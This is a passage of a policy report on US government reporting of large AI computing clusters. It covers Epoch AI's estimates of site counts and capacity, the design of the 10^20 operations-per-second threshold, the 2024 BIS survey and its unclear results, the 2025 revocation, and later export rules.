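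| Date | US sites over 10^20 at 16 bits | At 8 bits | Companies owning the chips (16-bit count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 20 | 6 |
| June 11, 2026 | 23 | 31 | 8 |

Of the 23 sites, Google had seven, Meta and Microsoft four each, Amazon three, and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX absorbed it) two. Oracle and two smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave and Fluidstack, had one each. The number of clusters had grown enormously, but the number of companies was still well within BIS's 2024 range.

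More sites have crossed the 16-bit line since June. Epoch AI's *Google Mesa* estimates that the Arizona site has 290,000 H100-equivalents, up from 63,000 in the June data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* adds two Meta sites, Los Lunas at 134,000 and Aiken at 147,000. These three bring the total to at least 26 sites, if the other estimates hold. The June data also projected that six more US sites would cross by December 1, which would bring the total to 32, though construction often runs late.

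The estimates also change. Lake Mariner, a site in New York State, is one of the 23 because Epoch AI estimated it at 110,000 in June. By October the estimate had fallen to 59,000, below the 16-bit threshold, and at the end of that month it rose to 293,000.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Warehouses and data centers look similar from above, so its researchers check for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and, above all, cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the size of the cooling system shows how much power the chips can draw.

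Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A statistical model fitted to hundreds of cooling products used the number and size of the fans to estimate that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

The researchers then convert cooling into IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing equipment, and IT power into chips:

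number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit speed of each ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Epoch AI estimates 129 megawatts and 58,300 Nvidia B300 chips at Meta's Aiken site, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip including overhead. Each B300 is about as fast as two and a half H100s, so the site has the equivalent of 147,000 H100s. Often nobody outside the company knows which chips a site has, so the researchers infer the type from what the company was buying at the time. In the best cases, the owner publishes the number of chips. For example, SpaceX's stock market listing documents described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors at Colossus 2.

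The method can give badly wrong estimates if the researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For computing capacity, it gives a factor of 1.3 for the record-holding sites and 1.5 for the others. In the June data, 17 of the 23 US sites estimated to be over the 16-bit line had more than 1.5 times the capacity it specifies, so they were probably over it. The other six, and four sites just below the line, could be on either side.

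A bigger problem is that the database is incomplete. It launched with 13 US sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% in September 2026, and the estimate for December 3 is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Standard Amazon buildings are hard to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. The researchers also concentrate on sites that opened in 2024 or later, so they could miss an older data center with new chips.

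Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites, so it has probably missed few record holders, but it could miss new clusters just over the threshold. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives its cutoff for inclusion as roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full size. That would have been low enough in 2024, when 100,000 H100s needed about 139 megawatts. At Aiken's efficiency, however, a cluster at the 16-bit line needs only about 89 megawatts, and one at the 8-bit line about 44.

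The count could also be too high, because a site isn't necessarily a cluster. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, if they have a common owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A campus of 110,000 H100-equivalents in two unconnected buildings is in the count of 23 but would be two clusters, each below the 16-bit line. Networks between campuses could also combine some sites into one cluster. Only the owners know how their buildings are connected, which is a reason to ask them.

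### Why use size at all

Size is a crude measure, but an owner can apply it without judging how dangerous its own models are, and the government can apply it before any model exists. A size threshold also exempts almost everyone from reporting. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost about $5.3 billion when it had its first 100,000 chips, so a university or start-up would not have crossed the threshold by accident.

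Large clusters are also hard to hide. Their owners need permits for generators and have to install chillers that are visible in satellite photos. BIS's rule had no inspections, but if a company had left a multibillion-dollar data center out of its reports, BIS might have found out about it from Epoch AI's website.

Satellite images could make reports unnecessary for a cluster's existence and location, two of the three facts that the order required. They are less useful for computing power, where estimates have errors of 30% to 50%, and they don't show the network or the users. Epoch AI has studied the Papillion site closely, but its entry still marks the listed user, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as speculative.

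The main argument for a size trigger is that the largest training runs need the largest clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take 145 days to complete that run and two years to complete one five times larger. A developer who wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs a bigger cluster. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

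A report on such a cluster can arrive well before the model, but the lead time is sometimes short. Construction at Colossus 1 began in late April 2024, and the site had its 100,000 chips a little over four months later. Larger sites take longer. Those that Epoch AI tracks take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power.

### Too high in 2024

The threshold was too high to catch every cluster that could train a leading model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best models of mid-2024, on about 16,000 H100s, or a sixth of the threshold at 16-bit precision. The run used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the model was also below the rule's separate threshold for models.

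The 10^20 threshold was poorly suited to BIS's stated purpose of counting the companies able to build dual-use foundation models, because it left out most of them. Such models could have as few as tens of billions of weights, and Llama 3.1 had 405 billion. The threshold is easier to defend if the purpose was to watch for dangerous new capabilities. A defender can argue that the order was aimed at the next generation of models, and that a developer who trained one slowly on a smaller cluster would still have had to report the model.

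### Too low a few years later

The opposite complaint is that a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary clusters. The counts above support this, since the number of US sites over the 16-bit line rose from none to 23 in eighteen months. Reaching the line is also getting cheaper. Scaling down Epoch AI's figures for Aiken gives a cost of about $3.4 billion in late 2026, compared with $5.3 billion two years earlier.

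But $3.4 billion is hardly ordinary, and the owners are mostly the same few companies. The extra work would have been modest for them. Google's staff, for example, could list seven clusters in one quarterly filing almost as easily as one. The objection will get stronger with newer chips, particularly if the threshold is measured in the fastest training format. At 4-bit precision, 40 racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips are enough to reach it, and many companies could buy that many.

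Both complaints can be true because they compare the threshold with different things. It was too high compared with the hardware needed for a capable model in 2024. By late 2026 it was very low compared with the largest clusters, at about 7% of Colossus 2 by the 16-bit count. Raising it would fix the second problem but make the first worse.

### Size and risk

Some risks don't depend on size, and the order partly reflected this. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models, and BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey. A thousand H100s, about 1% of a reportable cluster, can do that much work in about three days, using 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed. The order didn't lower the cluster threshold to match, so a laboratory could have trained a reportable biology model on a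 cluster too small to report.

A cluster's size also doesn't show who controls it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which meant that a different company, with its own models and safety practices, was now deciding what the chips would do. A report containing only the three facts the order listed (the site's existence, location and computing power) would not have shown this change, because all three stayed the same.

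Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, made the related objection that thresholds based on computing may miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Llama 3.1 shows that they can miss such models. The concern about open-source projects applies little to clusters, since a project without 50,000 H100s of its own would have had no cluster to report.

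Supporters of a size trigger can defend it as an easy way to decide which companies to question, even if size doesn't measure risk. The threshold then only has to pick out a manageable group that includes most of the companies worth questioning, and the government can use their answers to assess risk. This defense only partly fits BIS's version, which didn't require any questions about a cluster's users.

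### Training with less, and computing after training

Efficient training weakens the link between a cluster's size and what its owner can build. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model comparable on many tests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported training it in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Even measured at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for most of the work, that cluster had about 4% of the threshold speed. In 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it had used only 512 H800s for the additional training that turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

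The usual reply is that anyone can copy these methods, including the owners of the largest clusters, who then get even better models from them. That has mostly happened. For example, xAI said in 2025 that it used its full 200,000-chip cluster for the same kind of additional training on Grok 4. A size trigger therefore still covers the developers most likely to be at the frontier, but it is worse at covering everyone who can reach a given level of capability, a group that grows each year as methods improve.

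The additional training is mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. BIS's definition of training was broad enough to include it, so its operations would have counted toward the 10^26 threshold for a model. The definition of a cluster fits this training less well, because most of the work is generating attempts, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication between them. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released a model with 32 billion weights that it had trained this way on computers scattered around the world. The model was far from the frontier, but it shows that this stage of training doesn't need one large, fast network.

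The amount of computing done after training also complicates the picture. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the day after the proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register. Reasoning models perform better when they use more computing on each answer, so what an owner can do with one depends partly on how many chips are available to run it.

Operations per second is a poor guide to that as well, because software keeps getting more out of the same chips. Epoch AI found that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, can double the large model's speed at no extra cost. It also estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

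This undermines the requirement that the chips share one fast network, but size still matters. Running a million copies of a capable model takes a great many chips, and most chips are in large clusters. If the concern is how much AI work a company can do at once, the relevant figure is the total across all its sites, including sites with slow networks that could never train a large model together. BIS could have asked for that total in the same filing.

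### Fixed and moving thresholds

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. BIS promised to do so "as appropriate" but gave no schedule or formula. It noted that updates might limit how many more companies the rule would affect, so it apparently expected to raise the thresholds as chips improved.

BIS had also written 10^20 into the regulation, so it would normally have needed to propose an amendment and invite comments each time it changed the threshold. It took more than ten months after the order to publish the original proposal. At the growth rate since 2024, the largest site nearly triples in that time. Encode Justice suggested revising the thresholds twice a year, which would have kept up better because the largest site would grow by about 80% between revisions.

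A threshold could instead rise automatically. Epoch AI's best estimate is that the record grows 3.3-fold a year, so a threshold that started at 10^20 in September 2024 would have reached about 1.1 × 10^21 two years later, almost exactly the 16-bit speed of Colossus 2 that summer. But the estimate is based on only ten successive records, several of them set at the same sites, and when Epoch AI tested its sensitivity to errors, the results mostly ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. By the middle of that year, the automatic threshold would be about 2.8 × 10^21, above the 1.8 × 10^21 that Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2, so the rule would apply to nobody.

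Tying the threshold to the largest existing site avoids this. The same June 2026 data show how many US sites different rules would have covered:

| Date | Over 10^20 at 16 bits | At least a quarter of the largest site | At least half of the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| June 11, 2026 | 23 | 13 | 5 |

The number of sites at half the record or more is very steady, so this rule works much like a list of the top five. Its serious flaw is that it would reward companies for spreading their chips over many medium-sized sites, as Google does. None of the five sites in June 2026 belonged to Google, although it had more US sites over the fixed threshold than any other company. Google's seven largest sites together had about 1.28 million H100-equivalents, far more than the record site at the time. The quarter rule does better because it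 includes three of Google's sites.

Any relative rule also creates a problem for owners, who don't know how large their competitors' clusters are. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated Meta's Prometheus site at 770,000 H100-equivalents and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta at 769,000, which put them in fourth and fifth place. The difference is much smaller than the error in either figure, and neither company could have worked out its own rank. BIS would have to calculate the cutoff and announce it as an absolute number, perhaps every January. To do that reliably, it would also need reports from sites below the cutoff.

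Whether the threshold should rise as clusters grow depends on what the reports are for. A moving threshold suits a government that wants to follow the frontier, where new capabilities tend to appear first. But a cluster that could train a dangerous model in 2024 can still train it in 2026, and can probably train a more capable one with newer methods, however large other clusters have become. A government worried about such models should keep the threshold fixed or even lower it. BIS's stated purpose of measuring national capacity also favors a low, fixed threshold, since leaving out medium-sized clusters makes the total too low.

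BIS could have combined a fixed threshold with a higher cutoff that it reset annually. Owners above the fixed threshold, which would probably be lower than 10^20, would report location, chips and total computing power once a year. Those above the higher cutoff would answer detailed questions every quarter. The yearly reports would give BIS the data to set the cutoff, and a company like Google would have to list all its medium-sized sites.

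## What the government learned from the reports

AI developers reported large computing clusters to the Commerce Department in 2024. The department confirmed this that October in a single sentence, which didn't say how many clusters there were, how large they were, where they were or who owned them. It doesn't appear to have published any of those facts since, so most of what outsiders can say about the results is inference.

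### Who received the survey

The reports came from a mandatory survey that BIS issued on January 26, 2024. In the Federal Register, BIS described the recipients as companies identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The 2023 order, however, required a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, whether or not they developed models.

The difference matters most for companies that own chips but don't train models. Larkspur, the hypothetical cloud company with 110,000 H100s in Ohio, might never have received the survey, and Winston & Strawn noted that only companies that received one had to answer. The survey could work fairly well for a company like Google, which trains models in its own data centers. What a developer reported about rented chips would have depended on whether it thought it "possessed" them.

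BIS has not said how many companies it surveyed. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, refers only to "select companies". Knight (2024), in *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, expected the government to gain access to information about projects at OpenAI, Google and Amazon. This was a sensible guess about who trains large models, but it doesn't establish who received the survey. BIS's later estimate of "between zero and 15" companies counts those over the proposed rule's thresholds, not those it surveyed.

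How many companies answered is just as unclear. In the proposed rule, BIS referred to "companies that completed the survey", so presumably at least two did. It also described what would happen to companies that had submitted "complete information", which leaves open whether some had submitted less.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters that companies would have 30 days to respond, and she would consider any company that didn't want to comply "a red flag". Thirty days from January 26 was February 25, but Reuters reported on January 29 that the department still planned to send the requests soon, so some companies may have had until early March.

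The original survey answers included Colossus 1, one of the two largest known AI sites in September 2024, only if BIS surveyed xAI and the company reported the project before construction began in late April. The proposed rule would have made surveyed companies report any changes "since the survey", which suggests that BIS hadn't been collecting regular updates. When BIS published that rule, its information about clusters was probably more than six months old.

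### What the survey asked

The questionnaire for the AI survey doesn't appear to be public. The *U.S. Microelectronics Industry Survey and Assessment Overview*, from an earlier Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) study of chipmaking, is public and carries the same paperwork control number that BIS planned to use for the AI reports. A web search turns up no equivalent for the AI survey.

The best clues are in SIIA's comments on the proposed rule. The trade association complained about several "domains in the survey" as if its members had already seen them. One was benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's general performance. Another was evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where SIIA thought the questions needed to specify the right kinds of unwanted behavior. It also objected to the emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment. It thought BIS overestimated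 the role of outside evaluators, who usually can't decide whether a model is fit for release.

SIIA added that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had agreed since the survey on principles for calculating training compute. This suggests BIS had asked for that figure before the companies had a common method. SIIA also complained about encrypted attachments with the password in a separate email, a detail specific enough that it may describe how companies sent in their answers.

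All these hints concern models. The survey must have covered clusters in some way, since Commerce later said that companies had reported them, but nothing public shows whether BIS asked for a full inventory of chips or a single total. It also isn't clear whether BIS used the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second or also asked about smaller clusters.

### What officials said about the results

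Raimondo announced the survey at a Stanford event on the day BIS issued it. She said it would require companies to "share with us every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order's implementation, noted that she did not explicitly mention clusters. A law firm's summary, Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), is also about models.

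According to Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024), she said that day that the department was starting to require cloud companies to disclose when foreigners used their services to train large models. She was referring to the order's separate instruction on foreign customers, not to the cluster reports, and Commerce was only proposing that requirement.

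Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers "must likewise report large computing clusters able to train these systems". This describes a duty to report and could hardly describe results, because answers were not due for almost another month.

News coverage that day focused on safety tests. Boak (2024) reported for the Associated Press that companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. The survey may therefore have given BIS safety test results that it couldn't easily compare.

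The White House counted the requirement to report computing clusters as complete. Stanford HAI rated it only "in progress", partly because Commerce hadn't said which companies had to comply. By the end of May 2024, Stanford HAI had found no further conclusive evidence about its status. Lawyers were also unsure what the government had done. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, a legal note on Mondaq, connected the January statement to a survey only after BIS described the survey in September.

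Representative Jay Obernolte questioned Raimondo about the use of the DPA at a House budget hearing in June 2024. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024) quotes an exchange in which she defended the legal authority by naming AI, data centers, satellites and drones as modern defense technology. She didn't describe anything the department had learned from the reports. The foundation opposed the reports and published only part of the hearing, so she may have said more elsewhere.

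In its September 9 release announcing the proposed rule, BIS called the January questionnaire a "pilot survey" but gave no findings from it. BIS mentioned the pilot in one sentence and argued in the next that future reports would be vital. The trade publication MeriTalk, however, wrote that the pilot had "found" something about the information BIS was collecting.

In the Federal Register text from two days later, BIS wrote that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", the part of the order that covers both models and clusters. This implies that BIS had received information about clusters, though it didn't say so directly.

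Around the order's first anniversary, the Commerce Department stated clearly in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems had told it about their red-team results, the powerful models they planned to train, and their large clusters "capable of such training". The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), dated October 30, contains the same sentence. The two documents amount to one piece of evidence, because evidently either one office copied the other's wording or both used a shared draft.

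That sentence shows that some developers reported clusters, but not whether every developer did or whether other owners did. The White House also announced that agencies had completed every action the order required that year. For clusters, that claim went further than this evidence supports, because the order covered any owner.

The sentence is also hard to reconcile with BIS's September estimate. If even one company had reported an existing cluster above 10^20 operations per second, the range of "between zero and 15" companies should have started at one. The most likely explanation is that companies reported clusters below the threshold. "Capable of such training" is a looser test than the threshold, because a cluster at a third of the threshold can finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Alternatively, BIS may have kept its range vague to avoid revealing confidential answers.

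### Whether the answers changed policy

BIS didn't cite the survey as the reason for any of its proposed thresholds. The survey may have influenced the increase in the network-speed test from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, but BIS didn't explain that change.

The survey is a more plausible source for two smaller changes, BIS's instructions to owners to exclude sparsity and to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A bureau that had just received figures calculated in different ways by several companies would have had good reason to add both. CCIA and SIIA, whose members probably included some of the respondents, also asked for a consistent method. But anyone could have noticed the same ambiguities by reading the order closely.

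In a footnote, BIS cited a public article by Epoch AI researchers to support its claim that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Its own survey should have been useful here, since it had asked the leading developers about their models only months before. But confidentiality may have prevented BIS from citing the answers, so the footnote doesn't prove that they were poor.

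BIS also wrote that the government still needed to know how many American companies were developing dual-use foundation models or had the hardware to do so. The pilot evidently hadn't answered that question, which is unsurprising if it covered only companies BIS had already identified.

Lawyers expected the reports to influence later decisions. Wilson Sonsini thought they might lead to government funding for AI development, and Egan and colleagues thought they could inform export controls. No funding program or export control appears to cite the January answers. In the instructions for its other surveys, BIS currently tells companies that individual responses won't affect their eligibility for government funding. That wouldn't prevent it from using combined answers to argue for a new program.

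BIS has published general results from surveys of other industries, including circuit board manufacturing. Publishing such results is harder with only a handful of AI developers. If three companies reported clusters and BIS published their total computing power, each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined capacity of the other two.

### Requests for the records

The best-documented attempt to get records about the reporting requirement began before the survey existed. On November 14, 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked Commerce and its standards agency, NIST, for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The foundation sued on January 10, 2024, after neither agency had produced any. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) says the foundation wanted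 to find out why the administration had invoked emergency powers.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Complaint* (2024) quotes the requests, which sought records of the legal authority for section 4.2, certain officials' emails, and unpublished memos and guidance on AI. The foundation did not ask for companies' answers, which didn't exist yet. But the request to Commerce covered records up to the day the department began its search, so a late search could have turned up emails about the survey. Commerce refused to search the emails of whoever was in charge of carrying out section 4.2 because the foundation hadn't given a name or job title. That search might have been especially useful.

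The lawsuit's outcome is unclear. Docket entries on Law360 show that the foundation, Commerce and NIST were still filing status reports in April 2024, apparently in this case. A Justice Department list of court outcomes in records cases, which seems to cover 2024, includes three of the foundation's other suits but not this one. The suit does not appear to have produced any records about the survey's results.

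Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) shows that the nonprofit asked Commerce in August 2026 for the text of a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. It sued in September, and its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) apparently includes BIS among the defendants. The suit is about an executive order that Trump issued in June 2026, so it is unlikely to produce the 2024 survey answers.

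A FOIA request for those answers would probably fail because of the DPA's confidentiality clause. SIIA, CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce nevertheless wanted a specific promise that reports would be exempt. A request for the blank questionnaire or the number of recipients would have a better chance, because BIS created that information itself. Interviews with former officials, or audits by the Government Accountability Office or Commerce's inspector general, could also provide more detail.

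### What reports add to public sources

A government that only wants a rough map of the largest AI sites can get one from Epoch AI. Reports from owners are useful for facts that satellite images, building permits and company announcements don't show.

| Fact about a cluster | Public sources | Report from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and location of a large new site | usually | yes |
| AI chips inside an ordinary data center | often missed | yes |
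| Total computing power | estimate | yes, if BIS specifies how to count |
| Exact chip types and numbers | only if the owner publishes them | if BIS asks |
| Network between buildings | rarely | if BIS asks |
| Tenants | only if someone announces the deal | if BIS asks |
| Plans to expand | mainly new construction | if BIS asks |
| What the chips are computing | no | at most a general description |

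The most valuable reports under the order might have been about clusters that outsiders had missed. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and an owner who replaces ordinary servers with AI chips may not need a new building that outsiders would notice.

For sites that outsiders already know about, a report would mainly replace an outside estimate with the owner's figure. If Epoch AI estimates a typical site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, its usual margin of error runs from about 67,000 to 150,000. The owner has the purchase records, and BIS would learn the most from them by asking for the number of each type of chip, because it could then calculate total computing power the same way for every company.

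Another advantage of the reports is that they cover plans, particularly plans to use clusters that already exist. Outsiders can find the permits and construction work for a new campus, but they may not learn that a developer has agreed to rent an existing one until the companies announce the deal, which doesn't change how the building looks.

The January survey could give BIS more than a cluster report alone because it went to developers, each of which could describe both its hardware and the models it planned to train. BIS could have compared the two to see whether a planned training run was realistic. From a Larkspur report, BIS would have learned that 110,000 H100s existed in Ohio, but Larkspur might not have known what its tenant was training.

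Even a developer's answer describes its plans on only one date. The company could switch a cluster from training to inference the next week, or start a different model, without changing anything the order required it to report. BIS would also have had to rely on the company's word. IAPS wanted to let both employees and outsiders report to BIS voluntarily. Employees would be more useful for finding unreported clusters, since an outside expert who tests a company's model usually has no reason to know where all its chips are.

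### What happened to the data

When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, BIS had the survey answers and whatever else companies had sent it. Neither BIS nor Commerce appears to have said publicly what it did with this information. Federal agencies can generally destroy records only on an approved schedule, so BIS probably still has the answers.

The answers stayed confidential after the revocation because the DPA protects them, and BIS could still consult them. In August 2025 the Commerce Department sought approval to continue its general industry surveys, which it expected to take about 28,000 businesses roughly 11 hours each. A summary of the request by PRIA (2025), a service that tracks federal rules, doesn't mention the AI answers.

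The reported information about clusters would be a poor guide to today's clusters. The largest known site in November 2026 had about 15 times the capacity that Colossus 1 had in September 2024, and most companies had probably answered before construction of Colossus 1 began. The training plans may still be more useful. BIS could compare the plans developers reported in early 2024 with the models they later trained, and learn how much to rely on such plans if it asks for them again.

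## The 2025 revocation and the reporting rules since

As of early December 2026, no federal rule requires the owner of a large AI cluster in the United States to report it because of its computing power. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, he removed the instruction to collect such reports, and neither Commerce nor Congress has replaced it. The main reporting duties BIS has added since then concern American chips in other countries.

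### What the revocation did

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which made the revocations, justifies them all by objecting to diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism". It mentions AI only in the title of the 2023 order. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave a reason specific to AI, describing certain existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

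That reason doesn't fit the cluster reports very well. They would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster or required anyone to ask permission, and BIS had estimated that the whole industry would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting, including the reports on models. The reason makes more sense if the reports were a first step toward regulation, as some opponents feared.

The revocation ended the presidential instruction to collect information about large clusters, but it didn't remove BIS's legal authority to do so. That authority comes from the Defense Production Act, which a president can't repeal. A 2012 order delegated it to Commerce, and that order isn't among the 78 on Trump's revocation list. The revoking order also has a standard clause preserving any authority that the law gives to an agency. BIS could therefore still have sent a survey to every large cluster owner the day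 after the revocation.

A company that had never answered the January 2024 survey probably still had a duty to respond after the revocation, because BIS had issued the survey under the act. But BIS no longer had much reason to insist on an answer.

Both of Trump's orders also required officials to review earlier agency actions. The first assigned the review to the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council. The second assigned the AI part to the president's science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto. These three advisers had to identify actions that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance", and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed.

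The cluster reports could pass the test, because the new policy lists national security among its aims and BIS had justified the reports as a way to assess the defense industry. The officials don't appear to have published a conclusion about the reports.

### What happened to the proposed rule

The 2024 proposed rule never took effect, so BIS had nothing to repeal. It could withdraw the proposal, finalize it or take no action, and it seems to have taken no action.

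The best evidence is the regulatory agenda, a list of planned rules that federal agencies publish about twice a year. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) listed the highlights of BIS's spring agenda. The agenda still listed the cluster rule under "Final Rule Stage", which normally means that the agency plans to issue the rule next.

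The cluster rule's entry is weak evidence of what BIS intended. The publication marked new entries with an asterisk, and this one had none, so BIS had probably just carried it over. Commerce later withdrew another rule listed at the same stage, on how to end certain tariff investigations.

It is less clear whether the rule was still on Commerce's agenda in 2026. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized a later agenda and didn't include the cluster rule among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. This is very weak evidence that BIS had dropped it, because the firm covers rules that affect international trade, and this one mostly didn't. The firm's summary of the spring 2025 agenda also left the rule out, even though that agenda listed it.

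The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* announcements from July 2025 to mid-November 2026 include no final version of the rule (regulation identifier number 0694-AJ55), so the rule is best described as dormant.

Reviving the proposed rule would take some rewriting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposes the reports "under" the revoked order in its opening summary, and its explanation repeatedly relies on that order's instructions. The Defense Production Act could support a final rule by itself, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. BIS would probably still want new public comments, because the old ones discuss clusters from a time when the largest had about 100,000 H100s.

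### How much was lost

The law firm Mintz (2025) called the revocation symbolic to some degree, because agencies had already produced more than 60 of the studies, guidance documents and other items that the 2023 order called for. It added that the fate of pending requirements was now uncertain. The cluster reports were among those pending requirements, so the revocation had a real effect on them. BIS had run one survey but had not yet started the regular series.

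Supporters of the revocation mostly argued for faster innovation. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said that solving AI's problems mostly requires innovating faster. He blamed the revoked order on "AI doomers & decels", meaning people who want to slow AI down. His defense background is notable because military planners were supposed to be among the main users of the reports.

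BIS had argued the opposite when it proposed the rule, calling the information vital to ensuring that AI systems were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse. A cluster's address and speed don't show whether a model is reliable. Most of these goals depend on model test results, which companies also no longer had to report.

For clusters alone, the revocation mattered mainly because of its timing. The number of American sites above the computing-speed threshold started to grow quickly just afterward, and quarterly reports would have shown who was building them and what those builders planned next. Satellite images have since provided only part of that information.

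### Rules that borrowed the cluster definition

The revocation also removed the instruction behind a separate Commerce proposal from January 2024, which would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers training certain large models. The 2023 order had reused its default cluster definition in that instruction, including the single-site test.

Much of the legal basis for that proposal survives. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015, was still in effect. The proposal would also have made cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities, a requirement that came from an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Commerce could finalize the identity-check requirement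 under that order, but it would need a new justification for requiring reports on training runs. It doesn't appear to have finalized either requirement.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have attached another duty to the borrowed definition. Cluster operators would have had to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a very large model, keep records on them and be able to cut off their access. This would have revealed more about how people were using clusters than the federal reports did.

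A narrower California law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but puts no duty on cluster operators. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models, so American law still includes that threshold but no longer includes the one for clusters.

### Export rules for clusters abroad

BIS can also learn about clusters from export licenses, because an exporter has to identify the chips and who will receive them. Licenses cover American chips only when they go abroad, and the rules have changed several times since January 2025.

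A week before Biden left office, BIS published a framework usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule would in principle have required a license for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, with easier access for a top tier of countries. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. It warned the same day that an exporter might need a license if it knew that a foreign data center would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

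BIS planned to propose a replacement in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have again required American approval for AI chip exports to any country. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the official notice gave no reason and that an administration official described the draft as preliminary. It is unclear whether this draft was the replacement BIS had planned.

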